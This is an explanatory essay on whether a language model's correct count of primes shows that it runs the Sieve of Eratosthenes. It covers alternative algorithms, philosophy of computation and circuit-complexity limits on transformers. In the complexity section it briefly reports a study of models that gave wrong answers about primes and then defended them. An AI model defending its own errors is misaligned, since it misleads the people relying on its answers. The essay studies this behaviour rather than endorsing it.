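# Does a correct count of primes show that a language model uses the Sieve of Eratosthenes?

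## Counting primes, and how a language model answers

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. There are 25 primes up to 100. The eight below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The seven between 20 and 50 are 23, 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47, and the ten above 50 are 53, 59, 61, 67, 71, 73, 79, 83, 89 and 97. The other numbers from 2 to 100, such as 4 and 91 (7 × 13), are composite, which means that each is a product of smaller whole numbers.

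A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give the same answer. It may have used the Sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient procedure that finds the primes up to a limit by crossing out the other numbers. It may also have learned the number 25 from its training text, or guessed well. To find out which of these happened, we first need to know the possible explanations and roughly how a language model turns a question into an answer.

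Mathematicians write π(N) for the number of primes up to and including N. Commonly cited values are π(100) = 25, π(1,000) = 168 and π(10,000) = 1,229, and all three are easy to find online. PrimePages' *How Many Primes are There?* gives π(N) for every power of ten up to 10²⁵, and another page with the same title gives it for every multiple of 100 up to 1,000. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *A000720* lists π(N) for N = 1, 2, 3 and onward, so even a less common value such as π(57) = 16 is published. If a model was trained on a large part of the public web, its training data very probably states many times that there are 25 primes up to 100.

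### The sieve, step by step

To find the primes up to 30, write down the numbers from 2 to 30. There are 29 of them.

1. The first number is 2, so 2 is prime. Cross out its later multiples: 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 30. That removes 14 numbers.
2. The next number still standing is 3, so 3 is prime. Cross out its multiples from 9 onward (6 has already gone). Of 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30, only 9, 15, 21 and 27 were still there.
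3. The next survivor is 5. Its multiples from 25 onward are 25 and 30, and only 25 was still there.
4. The next survivor is 7, but 7 × 7 = 49 is past the end of the list. Stop.

The remaining numbers are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. That makes ten primes, which agrees with 29 − 14 − 4 − 1 = 10.

The sieve can stop this early, without checking the multiples of 7, 11 or 13, because every composite number up to N is a multiple of some prime no greater than √N. Suppose c is such a composite number, and write it as a × b, with both factors greater than 1. If a and b were both greater than √N, their product would be greater than N. So at least one of them is √N or less, and that factor is either prime or divisible by a smaller prime. The sieve has therefore crossed out c by the time it has dealt with the primes up to √N. The same reasoning explains why the crossing-out for 5 can begin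 at 25, because the smaller multiples, apart from 5 itself, are 5 times 2, 3 or 4 and have already been crossed out as multiples of 2 or 3.

For N = 100, the square root is 10, so the sieve needs only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. It removes 49 multiples of 2, then 16 remaining multiples of 3, 6 of 5 and 3 of 7 (49, 77 and 91), for a total of 74. The list from 2 to 100 has 99 entries, which leaves 99 − 74 = 25 primes.

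Eratosthenes was a Greek scholar of the 3rd and 2nd centuries BCE. *Faster enumeration of primes* (Harvey, 2026) notes that his own account of the sieve is lost, and describes its usual modern form, which crosses out multiples only of primes up to √N, before improving on its speed. The sieve is an algorithm in the strict sense, meaning a definite sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind, here every whole number N from 2 up. It lists the primes up to N, so finding π(N) requires counting them.

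### Other ways to reach 25

The way to answer that takes the least computation is to recall a memorised answer. A memorised answer is an output stored for a particular question and reproduced without any working out, in the way that most people know the capital of France. A model could also memorise the list of primes and count them. Counting correctly takes some work, but the model doesn't have to work out which numbers are prime, because somebody else did that when they made the list.

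Trial division does find the primes afresh, by dividing each number by smaller primes. The number 97 is prime because 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it exactly, and the next prime, 11, has a square greater than 97. The number 91 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, but it is 7 × 13, so it is composite. Testing every number from 2 to 100 this way and tallying the primes gives the count. Moffat and Hawking (2026), in *Speed Thrills*, describe six programs for counting primes that they run in front of first-year students, and four of the six are versions of trial division. The crudest tries every possible divisor and needs 497,503 divisions to count the primes below 1,000. The best of the four divides only by primes up to the square root of the number being tested, and needs 2,800 divisions to get the same count, 168.

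People, including programming teachers, often confuse trial division with the Sieve of Eratosthenes. For decades textbooks presented a two-line program as the sieve, but O'Neill (2008), in *The Genuine Sieve of Eratosthenes*, showed that it is a slow version of trial division. Her example is how each method handles the prime 17 when finding the first 100 primes, which run up to 541. The real sieve starts at 289 and counts up in seventeens, crossing out fifteen numbers. The two-line program takes the ninety-nine larger numbers that have survived so far and tests each for divisibility by 17. Both methods remove the multiples of 17 and end with the same primes, but they operate on different numbers in different ways, and O'Neill holds that such details determine which algorithm a program uses.

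One can also count primes without finding them. Lehmer, in *On the Exact Number of Primes Less Than a Given Limit*, traces this idea to the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre. The method uses inclusion and exclusion, which means subtracting too much, adding back the excess, and continuing to correct. The calculation for N = 100 is as follows.

- Start with 100 and subtract how many multiples there are of 2, 3, 5 and 7: 50 + 33 + 20 + 14 = 117.
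- A number like 6 has now gone twice, once as a multiple of 2 and once as a multiple of 3. Add back the multiples of 6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35: 16 + 10 + 7 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 45.
- A number like 30 has now gone three times and come back three times. Subtract the multiples of 30, 42, 70 and 105: 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6.
- The product of all four primes is 210, which is over 100, so the corrections end here.

The result is 100 − 117 + 45 − 6 = 22. These are the numbers up to 100 that none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides, namely 1 and the primes from 11 to 97. Take off the 1, put back the four primes used for dividing, and the total is 25. Theorem of the Day's *The Eratosthenes–Legendre Sieve* has the general rule, which one can arrange as

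π(N) = π(√N) − 1 + Σ μ(d) ⌊N/d⌋

Here d runs over 1 and every product of different primes up to √N, the brackets mean rounding down, and μ(d) is +1 if d has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The calculation doesn't identify any prime above 10, so someone who got 25 this way would not know from it whether 91 is prime. The method is exact, but people can make mistakes using it. The astronomer Ernst Meissel used an improved version in the 19th century to work out π(1,000,000,000), and Lehmer found that the published figure was 56 too low.

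The last family consists of estimates. Primes thin out in a regular way as numbers grow. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, establishes that the ratio of π(N) to N divided by ln N, the natural logarithm of N, approaches 1 as N grows. At N = 100, N divided by ln N is 21.7, a poor estimate. Other formulas do better. The table compares the true counts with three estimates, rounded to whole numbers. R(N) is a more elaborate formula that goes back to Bernhard Riemann, and PrimePages has the figures for 1,000 and 10,000.

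| N | π(N) | N / ln N | N / (ln N − 1) | R(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 22 | 28 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 168 | 145 | 169 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 1,229 | 1,086 | 1,218 | 1,227 |

Riemann's formula estimates that there are 168.4 primes up to 1,000, which rounds to the exact count of 168. The formula doesn't involve checking whether any individual number is prime. Up to 100, even guessing that about a quarter of the numbers are prime gives the exact count of 25.

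A heuristic can also lead to the correct count. A heuristic is a rule that favours some answers and is right for only some inputs, such as "a number is prime if it is odd, does not end in 5 and its digits do not add up to a multiple of 3". With 2, 3 and 5 included as exceptions and 1 excluded, this rule counts 28 primes up to 100, because it wrongly includes 49, 77 and 91. Someone who uses the rule and also remembers that those three are not prime gets 25, the correct count.

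### From question to answer in a language model

A language model takes text and produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or a short group of digits. The question about primes up to 100 is about ten tokens long.

The model's neural network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "100" can come to reflect that the question is about primes, and then transforms each list further. What a layer does depends on the network's weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusted repeatedly until the network got better at predicting text. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the software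 around it picks one, usually from among those with the highest scores.

One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again. Later passes can use the new token and the internal values the network computed for earlier tokens. The weights stay the same throughout.

The number of layers is fixed, so each forward pass uses the same number whether the question is about the primes up to 10 or up to ten million. In many systems a number of up to three digits is a single token, so the model can produce "25" in a single pass. An ordinary language model has no separate table of facts and no built-in calculator. If it has memorised that π(100) = 25, that knowledge is spread through the same weights that would have to carry out a sieve, if it had learned one, so nobody can check for it by opening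 the model and finding an entry.

### Answering at once, writing first, running code

The same model can meet the same question under quite different conditions, and what counts as evidence depends on which of them held.

A language model may answer at once. The number is the first thing it writes, and any work it did to find the number took place inside its layers. To get this behaviour, a user asks for the number alone and switches off any reasoning the system would otherwise do beforehand.

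A language model may write a chain of thought, the working it produces before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can write out the numbers from 2 to 100, cross out the multiples of 2, and refer back to what is left. It can just as well test numbers one by one, work through Legendre's sum, or write down the 25 primes from memory and count them. Many chat products hide this working or show only a summary, so a user who sees only "25" may be missing a page of text that came before it.

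The model may also answer by writing a program, which an ordinary computer runs, and then reporting the result. In that case the network does no counting. If the program is a sieve, then a sieve produced the answer, but the model only wrote the program and could have recalled it, since Moffat and Hawking observe that programs for this task are all over the internet. The program may also be a single command. In the mathematics software Sage, `prime_pi(100)` returns 25, and MathWorld gives `PrimePi` as the equivalent in the Wolfram Language. A reader can't tell from either command how the software counts the primes. Even a full program's name may not match its method, as with the two-line "sieve" from the textbooks.

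A user learns very little from the answer 25 about how the model produced it. Recalling the number, listing the primes and counting them, the sieve, trial division and Legendre's sum all give 25 when done correctly, so the answer doesn't change the relative odds a user would give these methods. It does count against N / ln N, which would have given 22, and against using only the last-digit and digit-sum rules, which would have given 28.

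## What it means to say that a model uses the sieve

Someone who says that a model uses the Sieve of Eratosthenes is claiming more than that its counts are right. The function π(N) gives exactly one number for each N, the number of primes up to N. The sieve is one procedure for finding that number, and trial division and Legendre's sum are others. The claim is that the model uses the sieve rather than another procedure, and it takes some care to say what would make that true.

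### One function, many procedures

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) held that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels. His example is a supermarket cash register. At the level he called computational theory, the register adds, and addition is the right operation because, for instance, the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill. At the level of representation and algorithm, it works on decimal digits, adding the rightmost ones first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. At the level of hardware, it consists of wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm with different hardware.

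For prime counting, the computational theory is the definition of π(N). The sieve, trial division and Legendre's sum are algorithms for computing it, and the hardware might be a pencil, a chip running a Python program or the layers of a neural network. Saying that a model uses the sieve is therefore a claim about its algorithm. A network could use the sieve without containing anything that looks like a written list. It could also get every count right without using the sieve.

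Marr added that the choice of algorithm often depends on how a system represents its data. The last digit of a decimal number shows whether it is a multiple of 2 or 5, but not whether it is a multiple of 7. In a list of whole numbers in order, the multiples of 7 fall at every seventh place, so the sieve can find them by counting places.

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the distinction to set a standard for theories of the mind. A theory is "weakly equivalent" to a person if it only reproduces the person's answers, and "strongly equivalent" if it also gives the algorithm the person uses to reach them. Computers routinely do arithmetic in binary, using operations that people don't usually learn at school, so a program can get every sum right and still be a poor account of how people add.

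In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they produce the same outputs and their intermediate states match. Each state S in one procedure must have exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other, and whenever the first procedure leads from S₁ to S₂, the other must lead from f(S₁) to f(S₂). By this standard, a computer that finishes a calculation by adding n is following a different procedure from one that finishes by adding 2n − n. Owen Flanagan, whom Buller was answering, thought this too strict and would have accepted either description as an explanation of the computer's behaviour.

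Taken literally, the standard is too strict for the sieve as well. For N = 100, someone who starts crossing out each prime's multiples at its square makes 104 crossings, counting repeats, while someone who starts at twice the prime makes 113. The intermediate states differ, but people would call both procedures the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Because the name covers a family of procedures, we must specify which differences matter for a test to be useful.

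Pylyshyn also described how to get evidence about a procedure without examining the machine's internals. If a calculator is especially fast at the logarithm of 1, it may have that answer stored. Psychologists apply the same idea to people by measuring reaction times. Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few items and then judge whether a test item was among them. Each additional memorised item increased the response time by about the same amount, whether or not the test item was on the list. This suggests that people went through the whole list every time, even after finding a match. Timing is of little use with a language model that answers at once, since each forward pass runs through the same layers whatever N is. Mistakes are more promising as evidence, because Pylyshyn lists error rates as another measure of how many steps a task takes, and Marr observed that different algorithms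 tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

### The machine that looks everything up

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by lookup. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply, it repeats the process with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

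An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. On the rough figures Block considers, an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target was a definition of intelligence. One could amend the definition to require sensible replies without an exponentially growing search, but Block pointed out that this concedes his case, since it sets a condition on internal processing. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the argument because he holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, makes it unintelligent.

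The example applies to primes despite both disputes. A table of π(N) for every N up to 1,000 has only 1,000 entries, so a lookup machine is practical for counting primes even though it is fanciful for conversation. Reading an entry is also different from crossing out multiples, whatever theory of intelligence one holds. Somebody may have used a sieve to compile the table, but then the sieving took place when they compiled it, just as a clever pun from Block's machine is the work of the programmer who thought of it.

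A table also has a last entry. When critics complained that his machine could handle only conversations up to a fixed length, Block replied that people have limits too, since they die. A person who really does sieve will also fail at some N for lack of time or paper, so failure at a large N doesn't by itself rule out the sieve. With more time and paper, the person could continue past that N, but the table could not go past its last entry. Block noted, however, that anyone who appeals to what a system would do with unlimited memory is already making a claim about its internal mechanisms.

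### Rules that agree so far

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem about which function someone is computing. He defined an operation called "quus". If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is their ordinary sum, and otherwise it is 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, every answer they have given fits quus as well as plus. Kripke's imagined sceptic argues that no fact about the person determines whether they were adding all along, and should now answer 125 rather than 5 when asked for 68 + 57.

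A less contrived example from prime counting is a rule that, whatever N is, crosses out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, except those four numbers themselves, and counts what remains.

| N | π(N) | Count after crossing out for 2, 3, 5 and 7 only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 120 | 30 | 30 |
| 121 | 30 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 168 | 231 |

The rule is right for every N up to 120 but fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. At N = 100 it crosses out the same numbers as the full sieve, in the same order, because the two differ only in their stopping condition and both stop after 7. So even a complete record of the steps at N = 100 would not show whether the system was following the sieve or this shorter rule.

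Kripke argued that the simplicity of plus compared with quus may help us choose between the two hypotheses, but doesn't identify the fact that would make one of them true. Buller distrusts simplicity for the more practical reason that the simplest procedure may not be the one the brain uses. Sternberg's results, for example, suggest that the brain goes on searching a list after it has found the item. The same caution applies to a neural network, because training rewards good predictions and doesn't require a simple method.

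Another reply is that the person's rule is plus because they are disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. He extended the point to calculating machines, which are also finite and can break down, so we can say what function a machine computes only by appealing to what its designer intended. That appeal isn't available for a language model, since its developers didn't specify a rule for counting primes. A user can test for the four-prime rule by asking for π(121) and π(1,000), but some other rule will always fit the larger set of answers. A claim that a model uses the sieve should state the range of N it covers, and evidence about how the system decides when to stop should carry more weight than another correct count.

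### Programs that people call sieves

People disagree about what counts as the sieve even when they can all read the code. The two-line textbook program keeps the first number p on a list, deletes every later number that p divides exactly, and repeats this on the remaining numbers. David Turner, who popularised the program in the 1970s, called it the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Runciman (1997), in *Lazy wheel sieves and spirals of primes*, also wrote that the sieve can be expressed very neatly in this style of programming, though it runs slowly.

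O'Neill counts the program as trial division because it tests every number left on the list for divisibility, whereas the sieve steps straight from one multiple to the next. She argues that adding the sieve's usual optimizations, such as starting at the square of each prime, would not remove this difference. In her example of finding the first 100 primes, a version that started at 17² would still test 45 numbers for divisibility by 17, whereas the sieve would cross off 15 multiples. She says that readers who feel the program is "morally" the sieve are confusing a mathematical abstraction drawn from the sieve with the algorithm itself. The amount of work also grows at different rates. For finding the primes up to n, it is proportional to n log log n for the sieve, n√n/(log n)² for ordinary trial division, and n²/(log n)² for the two-line program.

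O'Neill treats starting at p² and stopping at √N as optional, and her own program doesn't cross out a prime's multiples in one go. For each prime it stores the next multiple due, such as 289 for 17, and when it reaches 289 it replaces that entry with 306. Gibbons (2025), in *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes*, accepts her verdict and states the criterion that a genuine sieve eliminates the multiples of p without reconsidering the candidates in between. This criterion is more useful than strict strong equivalence because it admits both the 104-crossing and the 113-crossing versions, while still excluding programs that find multiples by testing every candidate. Someone could still use "sieve" more loosely, as Turner did, but would then need another word for the difference that O'Neill describes.

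A language model can produce the same confusion. When ChatGPT was new, the mathematician Siddhartha Gadgil, in *Sieving chatGPT*, asked it to program the sieve in Python. It gave a fair description of the method, saying that one marks all the multiples of each prime, but its code went through several faulty versions before one ran and gave the right primes. Gadgil accepted that version and noticed only afterwards that it wasn't a sieve. The program kept a mark for every number and skipped those already marked composite, as a sieve does. But for each prime, it computed a remainder for every number in the list except the prime itself. For N = 100, that takes 2,450 remainder tests, while the sieve makes 104 crossings.

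Gadgil rewrote the inner loop to generate the multiples directly. He reports that finding the primes up to a million then took under 0.05 seconds, compared with over 12 seconds for ChatGPT's code. Twelve seconds seems too short for the code on his page, which would need about 78 billion remainder tests, so the real gap may be much wider. The episode shows that a model's description, the name of its function and the list of primes it prints can all be consistent with the sieve even when the program uses a different method. It is not evidence of how well current models write code.

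### Knowing an algorithm

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, proposed a five-level scale for measuring how well a model understands an algorithm, which is a different matter from whether the model uses it. Their examples concern other algorithms, but the scale is easy to apply to the sieve.

| Level | What the person or model can do | A question about the sieve |
|---|---|---|
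| 1. Execution | Get simple cases right | How many primes are there up to 10? |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show the steps on a given input | Sieve the numbers up to 50, showing each crossing. |
| 3. Representation | Write code or exact instructions | Write a program for the sieve. |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Give an N for which the sieve needs exactly five primes. (Any N from 121 to 168.) |
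| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out what a change to the method would do | If crossing out began at 2p and not p², would the result change? (No.) |

Reid and Vempala tested the scale on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor and on the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the largest flow through a network of pipes or roads. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all OpenAI models released by 2024, with 23 students who said they understood the algorithm in question. The students' scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 5, which supports the ordering of the levels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 on every question. All three models were nearly perfect at writing code but did worse at working through examples, while the students did better on examples than on code.

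One question required a network on which Ford–Fulkerson needs exactly six rounds. Six of nine students described the easy answer, six parallel paths, and the other three didn't attempt the question. No model produced a working network in any trial. These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026. The gap between writing an algorithm and running it matters more here, because it shows that success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

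The scale doesn't measure which procedure produced an answer, and its authors don't claim that it does. Under their definitions, a person or model can answer using an internal algorithm that "may or may not be the same" as the one being tested. They also note that a fixed script could reach the first three levels.

### A checklist for "it uses the sieve"

People easily slide between three claims about a model that gives a correct count.

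"It computes" means that the model worked out the answer for this N rather than just recalling it. The claim would be true if the model used trial division, Legendre's sum, or an estimate from a formula.

A model "knows the sieve" if it can describe the procedure, program it and answer questions about it. Such a model could still recall the answer 25 from memory instead of using the sieve. A ten-line program, on the other hand, can carry out the sieve without being able to explain it.

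Anyone who claims that a model uses the sieve needs evidence on each of the following points. They should also say whether the sieving takes place inside the model's layers, in its chain of thought or in a program that it wrote.

1. **Marks on candidates.** The system keeps track of which numbers from 2 to N it has ruled out. Inside a network the marks could take any form, as long as distinct internal states correspond to "91 is out" and "91 is still in".
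2. **Generated multiples.** The system gets from 49 to 56 to 63 by stepping in sevens. If it tests 50, 51 and 52 along the way, it is doing trial division.
3. **A stopping rule that depends on N.** The standard sieve uses four primes for N = 100, five for N = 121 and eleven for N = 1,000. Going on past √N is wasteful but harmless. Always stopping at 7 gives wrong counts from 121 onward.
4. **Reuse at new N.** The same steps produce the count for values of N whose answers the model is unlikely to have memorised, within whatever limits of space it has.
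5. **Marks that cause the answer.** The count comes from the numbers left unmarked. If someone intervenes to remove the mark from 91 just before the counting, the answer should change from 25 to 26. If it stays at 25, the model may have crossed out numbers and then reported a figure from memory. Researchers have formal versions of this test for networks.

The first four points already separate the procedures that are easiest to confuse.

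| Procedure | Marks candidates | Generates multiples | Primes used depend on N | Works at new N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table of π(N) | No | No | No | No |
| Legendre's sum | No | No, only counts them | Yes | Yes |
| Two-line textbook program | Yes, by deleting them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program that ChatGPT wrote for Gadgil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crossing out for 2, 3, 5 and 7 only | Yes | Yes | No | Only up to 120 |
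| Sieve of Eratosthenes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

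## How much a model can work out before it writes anything

One way to check without an experiment whether a model used the sieve is to compare the number of steps the sieve takes for a given N with the number the network could have carried out before it answered.

### Counting the steps

For each prime p up to √N, a sieve that starts at p² crosses out ⌊N/p⌋ − p + 1 numbers, counting repeats. For N = 100, that means 49 for 2, 31 for 3, 16 for 5 and 8 for 7, or 104 in all.

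| N | Primes used | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1,411 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16,981 |
| 1,000,000 | 168 | about 2.1 million |

Harvey describes sieves from the 1970s that avoid some of this work by visiting each composite number exactly once. They would make 74 crossings for N = 100 and 831 for N = 1,000.

A model that answers immediately has one forward pass through several dozen layers. If each layer crossed out one number, the pass would end before the sieve for N = 100 was complete. For N = 1,000, it would end while the model was still crossing out multiples of 2.

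But a layer can do many things at once, and most crossings don't depend on each other. A machine with enough parallel parts could cross out 49, 56 and 63 at the same time. It would have to wait only to learn which numbers are prime, and that takes few rounds. The first round can start with 2 and 3, which are prime because no number below 4 is composite. Crossing out their larger multiples leaves only the primes up to 24. Crossing out the multiples of those primes settles every number up to 840, because the first composite number they miss is 29 × 29 = 841. A third round settles every number up to 727,608. The figure of 104 therefore counts against a sieve that makes one crossing at a time, as a person would, but not against a parallel one.

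The space for the marks is a firmer limit. For a question of ten tokens, the network holds ten lists of numbers at each layer, typically with thousands of entries each. Marks for the 99 candidates up to 100 would fit easily. The nearly one billion marks needed for N = 1,000,000,000 would not fit even if the network used every layer for storage. Harvey mentions versions of the sieve that save memory by sieving the numbers in stretches of about √N. For a billion, each stretch would need only about 31,600 marks, but the network would have to sieve about 31,600 stretches one after another.

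### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists describe such limits more generally with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits (0s and 1s) into an answer. It differs from the "circuits" that researchers look for inside trained models. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If all the gates work in parallel, depth corresponds to time.

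A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a fixed number. For example, a gate that checks for "at most three 1s" outputs 0 when given the bits 110011. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the circuits' depth stays the same for inputs of any length and their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) also defines deeper classes, starting with TC¹, in which the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

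Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, so that the bits in each number grow only as the logarithm of the input's length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the result and gave an intuitive reason for it. A shallow threshold circuit can compute each component of a transformer, and the number of layers is fixed, so connecting these circuits produces another circuit of fixed depth.

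No transformer can therefore solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal list several likely examples of such problems, including solving systems of linear equations. Most of the list depends on unproved assumptions, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) describes the same dependence, noting that a proof that some problem lies outside TC⁰ would immediately limit transformers too. Merrill and Sabharwal's list does not include testing whether a number is prime.

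They also say that the limits apply only to "large enough" inputs, and that a transformer might solve the same problems easily when the input is short. For a question about one number, the input length is the number of digits, so 97 has a length of two. They add that the proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as a model does when it writes out its working.

### Whether primality is outside TC⁰

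Some papers on language models nevertheless treat a transformer's inability to judge primality in one pass as settled. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied models that gave wrong answers about primes and then defended them. To explain the errors, they called primality testing "inherently sequential" and cited Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. They noted that the limit holds only for numbers above a certain size, but they also wrote that primality testing is outside TC⁰ unless standard conjectures are false, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports.

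Zhang and colleagues correctly reason that if primality were in TC⁰, it would also be in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory. But their argument also depends on primality being outside L, which none of the standard conjectures implies. They suggest that a low-memory test for primality would also make it possible to factor numbers with little memory, but a test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

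The paper's argument works better for another of its tasks, deciding whether a series of flights connects two cities. Graph connectivity, the general form of this problem, is at least as hard as every other problem in L. If TC⁰ is smaller than L, as most theorists believe, graph connectivity must be outside TC⁰. Nobody has shown that primality is hard in this sense.

Theorists have proved a lower limit on the difficulty of testing whether a number is prime. *A Lower Bound for Primality* (Allender, Saks and Shparlinski, 1999) considers fixed-depth circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. These circuits need an enormous number of gates to determine whether at least half of their input bits are 1. The paper shows that they could do this without so many gates if they also had gates that test whether a number is prime. Adding majority gates, which perform the same at-least-half test, lets such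 circuits solve any problem in TC⁰, so testing for primes must be at least as hard as every problem in that class.

The proof has three steps.

1. A circuit can use primality gates to test whether a number is a multiple of 3, by adding random multiples of 3 and checking whether any result is prime. From 33, every result is another multiple of 3, so none is prime except possibly 3 itself. From 35, primes soon turn up, such as 35 + 6 = 41. The same trick works for 5, 7 and other small odd primes.
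2. The circuit spaces out its input bits within a longer number, in such a way that the number and the count of 1s leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Tests for multiples of 3 then reveal that remainder. The circuit does the same for the other small primes.
3. The remainders determine the count. Any number below 105, for instance, has its own combination of remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7.

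A problem can be as hard as anything in TC⁰ and still be in TC⁰, so this result doesn't prove that primality is outside TC⁰. Allender (2023), in *Parting Thoughts and Parting Shots*, was "not very confident" that primality is hard for any larger class, and the best upper bound given there is P. AI systems have recently proved many results in complexity theory, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of such results dated October 7, has no title about primality testing or TC⁰.

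### Testing divisors in parallel

A user can set these open problems aside for small numbers. Every composite number below 121 has a prime factor of 7 or less, so a network could judge whether 91 is prime by checking divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 at the same time and then combining the four results. The checks don't depend on each other, so checking more primes takes more parallel parts but hardly any more depth.

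This approach works well beyond two digits. Zhang and colleagues used primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and 34 parallel checks, one for each prime up to 139, would determine whether any number in that range is prime. For numbers up to a million, 168 checks are enough. The theorem about TC⁰ therefore doesn't explain the models' errors. The models may not have learned the necessary checks, or may not have used them.

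A shallow circuit can check whether one number divides another, even when the numbers are long. In *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”*, Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2014) restate the main theorem of their 2002 paper, that division is in TC⁰, and retract only part of a side result. This result doesn't put primality in TC⁰, because the number of possible divisors grows too quickly. A circuit using trial division might have to check about 455 million primes to determine whether a 20-digit number is prime.

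Storing the answers also takes little depth. Allender and colleagues use the basic fact that a shallow circuit can compute any function of a sufficiently short input, because it can contain the entire table of answers. A circuit could recognise every prime up to 1,000 with 168 AND gates, one for each prime, a single OR gate to combine them, and a few NOT gates on the input. A large enough shallow circuit can do the same for any finite range.

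A network could count primes in a similar way. Suppose it stored the 30 primes up to 120 and compared N with all of them at once. The number of stored primes no greater than N is π(N), which is 16 when N is 57. This method gives the right count for every N up to 120 without crossing anything out or dividing.

### What written working adds

When a model writes out a chain of thought, it runs another forward pass for every token. The number of sequential steps it can perform therefore grows with the length of the chain and is no longer limited to what fits in one pass.

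In 2023 the two researchers who had proved that limit worked out how much a chain of thought adds in theory. The gain is slight if the number of written tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, but if it can grow as a fixed power of that length, transformers with a small change to their design can solve exactly the problems in P. These include primality testing, as Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had proved two decades earlier. So some transformer could in principle test whether a number of any size is prime by writing out its working, though this doesn't mean that a particular trained model has learned how. Zhang and colleagues found that asking the 2023 models to think step by step reduced their error rate on primes from over half to 10% or less.

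Extra tokens can help even if they have no content. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit in TC⁰ if enough filler tokens are added to the input. Each gate gets its own token position, where the network averages the gate's inputs and compares the result with the gate's threshold. Filler gives the network more places to compute in parallel, but no more layers. A prompt that lists every number from 2 to N has a similar effect, because each candidate then has its own position. This check therefore works best when the question is as short as possible.

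Written working also has to be long enough to contain the full procedure. The number of crossings grows slightly faster than N, so each extra digit in N multiplies the work by more than ten. A full sieve for N = 100 fits on a page or two. For N = 1,000,000, it would take over two million tokens, even at one token per crossing, so a model that writes a single page before giving π(1,000,000) has not written out a full sieve. Some providers report how many hidden reasoning tokens a model used, so a user can sometimes make the same comparison without seeing the text. Even working of the right length may not be what produced the answer, and testing that takes experiments.

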